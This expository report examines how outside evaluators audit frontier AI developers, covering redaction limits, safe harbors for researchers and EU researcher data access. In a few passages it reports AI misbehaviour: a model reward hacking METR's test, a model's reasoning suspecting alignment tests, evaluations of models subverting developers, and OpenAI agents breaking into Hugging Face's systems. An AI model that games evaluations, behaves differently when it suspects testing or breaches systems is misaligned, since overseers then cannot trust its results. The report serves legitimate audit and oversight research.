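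Apollo also faces a limit on publishing what it learns in conversations. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo can look for logs that confirm this. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

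Such a rule is reasonable because engineers misremember things, and a report that quotes a casual remark may present a guess as a fact about the company. But the remarks OpenAI would be least willing to confirm are often the ones an auditor most needs. Readers who learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to a remark can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken or the company found the remark embarrassing.

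The rules on who can talk to Apollo make this worse. NPR reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and that if anyone else contacts the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a serious complaint with Apollo in private. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but they would need to know whom to ask for.

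Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurances at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. These accounts can both be true, because an auditor can have access to a model's raw reasoning without knowing what worries the people who built it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

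METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an independent audit, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

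### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo was objecting that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment in the pilot so far that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. In OpenAI's reading, according to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, the assignment extended only to "one part of one model's training". Even before this dispute, Apollo had said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

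OpenAI's description of the pilot is broader, listing public and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems, flagged behavior and researchers who can provide context. But OpenAI offers "selected" models and "relevant" training data, so it could supply something from every category and still leave Apollo with a narrow view. The list covers only the first of two stages, so access could widen later. In November OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

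Whether the narrow scope undermines the pilot depends on which claim Apollo is testing. Records from part of one training run could disprove the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, but they could not confirm it for the rest of training. Training records alone provide very little evidence about another claim, that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.

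Apollo could make this complaint in public because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. By contrast, METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and it said the tests did not count as audits.

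### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's work at Anthropic shows how a redaction clause can affect a finished report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. They also saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

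METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses at the top that Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

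The main evidence still public is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A skeptical reader could conclude from these numbers that the acceleration is modest. METR's staff saw more evidence, but readers can't check how much the hidden evidence should have changed their view. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to examine it.

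In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report at all. Accepting the redactions seems right for a first attempt, but it would be a bad precedent for an audit that a regulator had to rely on.

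The public learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a confidential version, gave a central estimate slightly under 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review too, but the redaction clause did not stop METR from contradicting the company.

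METR has criticized Anthropic under similar conditions before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a review of another Anthropic report the previous autumn, however, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

Another METR project needed far fewer redactions. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no company withheld anything important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

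The difference is probably due to the subject. Evidence about how fast a company's research is going largely reveals how it does that research, which is what a rival wants to know. Confidentiality should restrict an audit of loan advice less, because approval rates reveal little about how to build a chatbot.

### Leaks and the limits of whistleblower immunity

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR saw metrics on Anthropic's training methods and computing power that could save a competitor months of experiments. METR says it sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Evaluation groups are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they got no sensitive information in either incident.

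Confidential information can also leak from a developer's staff to an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and the researchers dispute the accusation. METR is one of OpenAI's invited evaluators, but an agreement that lets METR see some records doesn't authorize every employee to send METR other records.

US trade secret law protects some insiders who disclose secrets, but it would do little for one who disclosed them to an outside evaluator. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives a person immunity from federal and state trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. An outside evaluator is not an official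 and is not usually anyone's lawyer.

The statute covers disclosure to officials "either directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that telling the evaluator was an indirect disclosure to an official. That argument would probably need evidence that the evaluator was passing the information on to an official. It would also fail if the employee was worried about something dangerous but legal, as many concerns about AI are. The immunity only blocks trade secret claims and does not give a dismissed employee their job back.

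An employee who suspects that the name gap breaks discrimination law can give the developer's internal bias tests to a regulator in confidence without incurring trade secret liability, but this immunity doesn't cover sending the same file to the loan team. The immunity applies to any individual, so members of the loan team could also use it if they found evidence of illegal discrimination while working under a confidentiality agreement. They could report that evidence to a regulator even if the developer had struck it from the team's public report.

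### What the public loses

To preserve secrecy, a developer may withhold evidence from the auditor, or let the auditor see it but keep it from readers. Withholding it from the auditor is usually worse, because an auditor who has seen everything can at least correct a misleading result before publishing the conclusion.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the individual runs and found that the model had earned some of its successes by reward hacking. If METR had received only the scores, it would have published an estimate more than twice the corrected one.

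In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, an auditor who saw only the model's answers, and not its reasoning, would also have trusted them too much. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn skills. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

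By this standard, the limits on staff conversations and on the scope of Apollo's pilot are more worrying than the redactions in METR's report. Redactions do still matter, even for a simple statistic. Suppose the loan team gets the developer's logs and finds that the chatbot approved 50% of real applicants in one group and 48% in the other. The developer lets the team publish both rates but removes the number of applicants, because rivals would like to know how many people use the product for loans. The 95% margin of error on the gap, *m*, depends on that number:

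$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 9,806 applicants in each group, the margin is about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the two-point gap. With 500 in each group, the margin is about 6.2 points, and the gap could easily be noise. The team can't solve the problem by publishing the margin instead, because a rival could use the formula to work out *n* from it. The team could publish only its conclusion that the gap is statistically significant, but readers would have to take that on trust.

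How far readers can trust an audit report depends on whether the auditors have the right to disclose redactions. If auditors can't say whether the developer made cuts, readers have to suspect every clean report. The right to disclose makes a statement that nothing important is missing informative, and a developer that cuts heavily loses credibility. This right is a very small burden on the developer, since "we removed the number of applicants" reveals no secret.

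A good compromise is to give the full report to someone who is neither the developer nor a competitor. OpenAI's board committee partly fills that role for Transluce. A regulator would fill it more convincingly, and state audit laws could make that possible. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs may also help by letting an auditor confirm some claims without seeing the trade secrets behind them.

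### Proposed standards

Every contract described here is different, which makes the resulting reports hard to compare. The standards available so far are voluntary, and experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

AEF-1, a standard published by an association called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to a progress report by METR (2025), whose staff contributed to the standard. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The relevant facts would include OpenAI's approval of the staff, the access requests it declined and its right to redact the report. Evaluators helped write the standard, so it reflects what they want from developers. Developers don't have to agree to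 its conditions, but evaluators who follow it must explain any poor terms they accept.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks for reports to state the claim they test, the version of the system, the budget and the checks for problems such as reward hacking. These are good requirements, but they are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so they don't help an evaluator in a dispute over redactions.

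Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require auditors to have more access and to rely less on the developer's word.

On that scale, a six-week review of tests that OpenAI helps to select belongs near the bottom, however skilled the reviewers are. Even during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR relied on records and interviews that the company provided. A developer that wanted to mislead its auditors could leave out the worst test results, and these contracts would not reliably expose the omission. Reaching AAL-4 would require a way for auditors to check the company's records against what its computers did.

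## Safe harbors for researchers who test without permission

Computer security researchers faced legal threats long before AI auditors did, and many companies responded by promising not to sue them. Such a promise is called a legal safe harbor. Several AI developers offer one to people who look for security holes, but it usually doesn't cover tests for bias.

### How the promise works in computer security

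A company's vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what outsiders may test, what they must avoid and how to report a flaw. The company may also run a bug bounty, which pays for useful reports. The safe harbor is usually a few sentences in the disclosure policy or the bounty rules. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from its other site rules.

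Hacking law in both the US and the UK depends on whether access was authorized, so a company that declares testing authorized gives up most of its hacking claim in advance. If it also waives its terms of service, it gives up its contract claim as well.

In return, the researcher has to act in good faith. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, defines good-faith security research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's policy on hacking charges. Extortion disqualifies a researcher. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith, and never to withdraw protection retroactively. That advice matters because a company embarrassed by a finding has a motive to doubt the researcher's intentions.

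### Extending the promise to AI

The security definition doesn't cover tests for bias. To close this gap, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting research into any flaw in a system's behavior, including outputs that the developer's own usage policy forbids. Its co-authors included Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned.

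Under the legal half of the proposal, a developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no section 1201 claims, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. The promise covers "any legal action", so it would rule out trade secret claims too.

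Developers sometimes describe testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the New York Times's research into its model as hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

To be protected, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and stop if they came across someone else's data. They would also have to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They wouldn't need advance approval, but they would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

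A developer that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so the other half of the proposal is a technical safe harbor. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not limit research because it might hurt the company's interests. Someone would have to distinguish researchers from abusers, and Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

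One option is for developers to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers before they test and give them access through traceable API keys. Each organization would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which developers already donated computing credits, could help choose the organizations. The University of Michigan set a precedent by acting as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

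The alternative is to review suspensions after they happen. The developer would publish its criteria, answer appeals by a deadline, explain its decisions and restore any account it had wrongly penalized. Ideally, an independent body would review the process. This approach suits the loan team better if it wants to keep its test secret, but the audit stops while the appeal is pending.

A follow-up paper from 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addresses how third parties should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne lists it among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbor. Coordinating disclosure is a problem because the same flaw can appear in several companies' models. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organization. If the loan team found a name gap in five chatbots, it could have to follow five disclosure policies and wait out five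 confidentiality periods before publishing the comparison.

Brundage and colleagues recommended a more conditional version in January 2026. They want both policymakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbors for auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a "liability gap". Under blanket immunity, for example, customers would have nobody to hold responsible if a tester copied and leaked their private conversations.

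### What developers promise now

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. The main advance since then is a standard text that any company can adopt, which HackerOne (2026) announced on January 20.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" should cover a chatbot that treats people differently based on their names or habitually lies to users, unless the developer intended that behavior. The results must mainly serve the security or safety of the system or its users. Users include a loan applicant who asks the chatbot for advice, but may not include one whose bank consults it without telling them. Researchers who find a gap in treatment should therefore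 report how it affects people who use the product directly.

A company that adopts the statement agrees to exempt this research from its terms "on a limited basis" and not to sue. Researchers have to report their work to the company while the program is active, so the loan team couldn't publish its results without reporting them and claim protection later. The table compares this text with the 2024 proposal and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025.

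| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's text | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for bias and deception | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Lawsuits by the company | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out for covered security research |
| Who decides on good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, under HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic alone |
| Account suspensions | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, and appeals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
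| Publishing a flaw | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No rule on timing | After written notice from Anthropic |

Anthropic's policy excludes red-teaming, adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Its other rules wouldn't suit an audit like the loan team's, which has to send 19,600 prompts and keep the answers, because they prohibit tools that generate substantial traffic and keeping any data collected. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules.

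The wording of these promises determines how firmly they bind a company. Anthropic can change its policy at any time. The old version still covers flaws disclosed before a change, but it doesn't protect a researcher who is halfway through a long audit. Companies that adopt HackerOne's AI text have to ask HackerOne to switch it off. In either case, a researcher who had relied on a published promise would have a decent argument that the company couldn't go back on it.

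Anthropic also runs a bug bounty through HackerOne. The May 7, 2026 version of the program has its own safe harbor wording, under which Anthropic again decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The program excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for "universal" jailbreaks that could expose flaws in high-risk areas, but researchers had to apply.

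OpenAI has gone further in some respects. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. On March 25, 2026, it launched a bounty for safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

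The loan team would struggle to meet the last condition, because a gap that shows up only across thousands of answers may have no discrete fix. Oddly, OpenAI invites people to extract information it keeps secret, the riskiest kind of testing under trade secret law, yet a test of ordinary loan advice has no clear place in the program. The announcement doesn't mention suspending researchers' accounts. SecurityWeek reports that the program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions.

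Other developers set similar limits. Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta's program as restricted to privacy and security issues and found no program at DeepSeek. In a security notice valid until June 2026, xAI directed reports of security bugs to its HackerOne bounty and reports of jailbreaks to a separate email address.

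Developers have sensible reasons not to pay for these reports. A bounty works best when each report describes one bug that an engineer can reproduce and fix, and a reward for every rude answer would bring in a flood of reports. But a developer could leave bias out of its bounty and still promise not to sue people who test for it or suspend their accounts.

Adopting HackerOne's text doesn't automatically achieve this, because the text doesn't change the scope of a company's program. A company could display the safe harbor badge on its profile and still list its chatbot's answers as out of scope. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and assigns their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours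 a year.

### No safe harbor in the new AI bills

Legislators could create a safe harbor that developers cannot withdraw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

State legislatures have since passed several AI laws without filling the gap. In August 2026, disclose.io, a project that promotes disclosure policies, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten had a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. Several mentioned "good faith", but only for developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing, so those clauses don't cover independent testing. The federal FRONTIER Act,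 introduced in July 2026, has no provision for security research either, and it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in the areas it covers.

Connecticut's law comes closest to a safe harbor. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access or access that exceeds authorization, so an authorized security test isn't a cyberattack. Developers therefore don't have to include such tests among the risks they plan for, but they can still treat them as misuse and suspend the tester. The definition also doesn't help bias auditors, since a bias audit wouldn't be a cyberattack under any of the definitions.

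The bills could even make testing harder, because a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks suspicious. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* calls this an inference, since no bill orders developers to filter prompts. But filters already hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to help with the analysis, so its staff had to run an open-weight model on their own machines.

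In draft guidance from January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not published a final version by late August 2026.

### Impostors, copycats and friendly researchers

Developers' worry that criminals would call themselves researchers is a weak objection to the legal safe harbor. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud would break the safe harbor's conditions and lose its protection, however they described themselves. The developer gives up only its claims against people who followed the rules.

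The objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbor, because suspensions are meant to stop harm before anyone has investigated it. Suppose a filter suspends 1,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to researchers. All 20 researchers appeal, and so do 98 of the other account holders, falsely claiming to be researchers. Only 17% of the 118 appeals are genuine, so the developer can't take people at their word. If a check with the researchers' institutions confirms 19 of the 20 researchers and mistakenly passes 2 impostors, 90% of the restored accounts belong to researchers. Independent verification therefore solves most of the problem, though it wrongly keeps out one researcher.

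An ordinary appeal gives researchers much less protection than a safe harbor would. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. Most of the bans may have been correct, and the figures don't show how many appeals came from researchers.

Rivals might also use a safe harbor as cover for distillation. HackerOne's text gives duplicating an AI system to create a competing product as an example of conduct that may not be good-faith research.

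A limit on the number of prompts would also help. If each approved project could send 100,000 prompts, the loan team would have five times what it needs. A distiller would need 160 approved projects to match the 16 million exchanges in the campaign Anthropic described. The largest bias audits would exceed the limit and need special permission, which seems acceptable if it lets most audits go ahead.

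A harder problem is that developers may pick friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff improved their chances of getting into its access programs. This impression comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, an unrepresentative group, but the developers' incentive is clear. Longpre and colleagues propose letting outside institutions approve the researchers. They concede that this could fail if developers accepted only a few institutions or excluded those critical of them.

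Universities have biases too, and one that is responsible for misuse of its keys may reject an aggressive test. An independent artist like Southen may have no institution to vouch for him. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that developers define "vetted" in writing so that people without an institution can qualify. For the same reason, appeals after a suspension would have to remain open to everyone.

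Advance approval also alerts the developer, because a key issued for research would identify the loan team's prompts as an audit. As a compromise, the team could file its plan with a university before the test and use an ordinary account. If the developer suspended the account, the university could confirm that the plan was genuine and predated the suspension. The team would lose some time, but the developer would learn about the audit only after its model had answered many of the questions.

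### What a developer's promise can't do

A developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its consent makes charges of unauthorized access harder to prove, but doesn't help when the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly generating certain content, especially with image and video models, can be a crime in some places even for a researcher. They recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for this work, which may require legislation.

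An AI developer's safe harbor doesn't bind other companies. If a bank's loan assistant runs on the developer's model, the safe harbor won't stop the bank from suing over a test of its website, so researchers would want promises from both. HackerOne's safe harbor text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and it offers limited help if a third party sues. The company will make it known that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks and the company has the information.

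Even a researcher with both safe harbors sees only what any other customer sees. The developer doesn't have to hand over weights, logs or internal test results, or keep the model unchanged until the test is finished. Longpre and colleagues describe a technical safe harbor as a precondition for deeper access, and it is useful because a team that could lose its account at any moment can't do sustained work. But neither safe harbor would give the loan team a right to read any document showing that the developer already knew about the name gap.

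## Researcher access to online platforms

Researchers who study social media and search engines have faced the loan team's problem for more than a decade. In the European Union they now have an access mandate, a law that, unlike a safe harbor, obliges companies to hand over data. The mandate, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, covers even internal records, but regulators had reportedly approved no applications for them by mid-September 2026.

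### Five ways to audit a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) described five designs for testing whether a platform discriminates. Its lead author, Christian Sandvig, later went to court over the US hacking statute.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. US regulators set an early precedent for forcing companies to allow this in 1984, when they required airline reservation systems to give anyone who asked the ranking criteria and their weights. American Airlines owned one of these systems, SABRE, which travel agents used to book flights. The airline's staff had ranked American's flights above better ones, a practice they called "screen science", and its president told Congress that the airline had built the system for this purpose.

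Internet platforms treat their algorithms as trade secrets, so auditing their code today would need a rule requiring disclosure. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such an audit would reveal much, because bias often depends on the data that the code processes. Reddit published most of its ranking algorithm, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did.

In a user survey, researchers ask people what the platform showed them or have them share their search results. This doesn't interfere with the platform, but people misremember, and without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a difference. Software that records the screen solves the memory problem.

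The other three designs send requests to the platform. A scraping audit uses a script to make repeated queries. An audit with fake accounts, or "sock puppets", uses programs that pose as users, so the researcher can change one trait at a time. The last design recruits people to do the same thing by hand. Sandvig and colleagues considered it the most promising because human testers were unlikely to violate the hacking statute. They found it absurd that researchers could hire people to run these tests but might not be allowed to use a program that poses as a person.

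In 2014, scraping and fake accounts carried the most legal risk. A lawyer had told one of the paper's co-authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal, and some scholarly associations held that researchers must not break a site's terms, so results obtained that way could be unpublishable. *Van Buren* and *Sandvig v. Barr* have since reduced the criminal risk in the US. The law now hinders code audits most, because researchers can choose to accept the risk of scraping but can't lawfully get secret code unless the company agrees or a law compels disclosure.

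The loan audit combines scraping with invented identities. The team could instead recruit 980 people to type 20 applications each into ChatGPT. At one application a minute and $15 an hour, that would cost about $4,900. This design would avoid OpenAI's ban on automated extraction and test the product that real applicants use. But Facebook's treatment of researchers shows that a company may still object to a study that relies on volunteers.

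### How platforms cut researchers off

Facebook's terms prohibited automated data collection and fake accounts. In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, on behalf of several journalists and researchers, asked the company to add a safe harbor for public-interest work that protected users' privacy. Facebook never adopted it. The 2024 proposal for AI developers is much the same.

The best-known dispute involved the Ad Observatory at New York University. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. This was a user survey in which software recorded what users saw, so the researchers didn't have to rely on users' memories. Sandvig and colleagues had expected this design to avoid trouble over terms of service. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and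 in August 2021 it disabled their accounts.

Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required, but in this case the argument was weak. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's code and said that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Platforms do have to worry about tools that copy data from their pages, especially after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

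AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had a similar experience with Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers let a browser add-on record their feeds, and the results suggested that Instagram favored pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that it was breaking Instagram's terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project that July because it couldn't afford a legal fight with a company that large. Facebook denied threatening to sue. No court ruled on whether either project had done anything wrong.

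Platforms later withdrew tools they had offered voluntarily. X ended free access to its research API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed researchers and journalists how public posts were spreading (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, an independent British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

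### Applying for internal data under Article 40

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these services to give data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or minors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure and has applied since October 29, 2025.

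1. **Application.** Researchers apply through an online portal. They must belong to a university or another research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, explain why they need it, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that they can live anywhere, provided the research concerns risks in the EU.
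2. **Vetting.** The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or gives reasons for taking longer. Researchers can file with their own country's regulator instead, but it only gives an initial opinion.
3. **Request.** If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the data, the deadline and the conditions of access.
4. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
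5. **Mediation.** A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the parties have 20 working days to begin and at most 40 more to finish.

If every step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or the time the company has to supply the data. That delay is tolerable for a study of last year's election, but an AI model may have changed several times by then.

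The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind recommendations, ad prices, content moderation records, and the results of tests that a company ran before launching a feature. Those test results are close to the internal bias tests that the loan team wants. Article 40 also lets regulators, but not researchers, demand an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it.

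### What happens when a platform claims a trade secret

Article 40(5) allows a company to seek changes to a data request on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". In either case, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then considers whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm is, and how far the planned safeguards reduce it.

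According to the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how a company provides access, not to refuse it automatically. If the loan team requested a developer's bias tests, for example, the developer might object that the files would show rivals which training methods had reduced the name gap. The regulator could then require the team to read the files in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that prevents people from removing the data. The system's operator must give each researcher a separate login, record their access and supply enough computing power for the project.

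The company can be that operator, which would let it watch what the team reads, as a developer can with embedded evaluators. An independent operator would be better for an audit. The delegated act allows one but leaves the choice to the regulator.

Article 40 gives researchers more freedom to publish than the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their invited evaluators. Researchers commit to publishing their results, subject to the rights of the service's users, and the company gets no general right to redact the report. However, the regulator can consider a proposed nondisclosure agreement when it sets the conditions for access, so a company could try to regain some control by proposing one.

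The law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to go to court to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law. It is still unknown how regulators and courts will treat a disputed trade secret, because the early applications stalled well before that stage.

### The first applications

Regulators had received 49 data access applications from researchers by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and the topics included AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official.

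In September, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators still hadn't approved any applications for platform data, according to notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She also said that the catalogs in which platforms must describe their data were superficial, so applicants often have to guess what a company holds.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), however, reported that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch had filed its request in the first week of the new rules, asking how many people still visit websites after a search instead of stopping at the summary. Weller spoke 12 days after the article appeared, so it was probably describing an application that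 was still pending.

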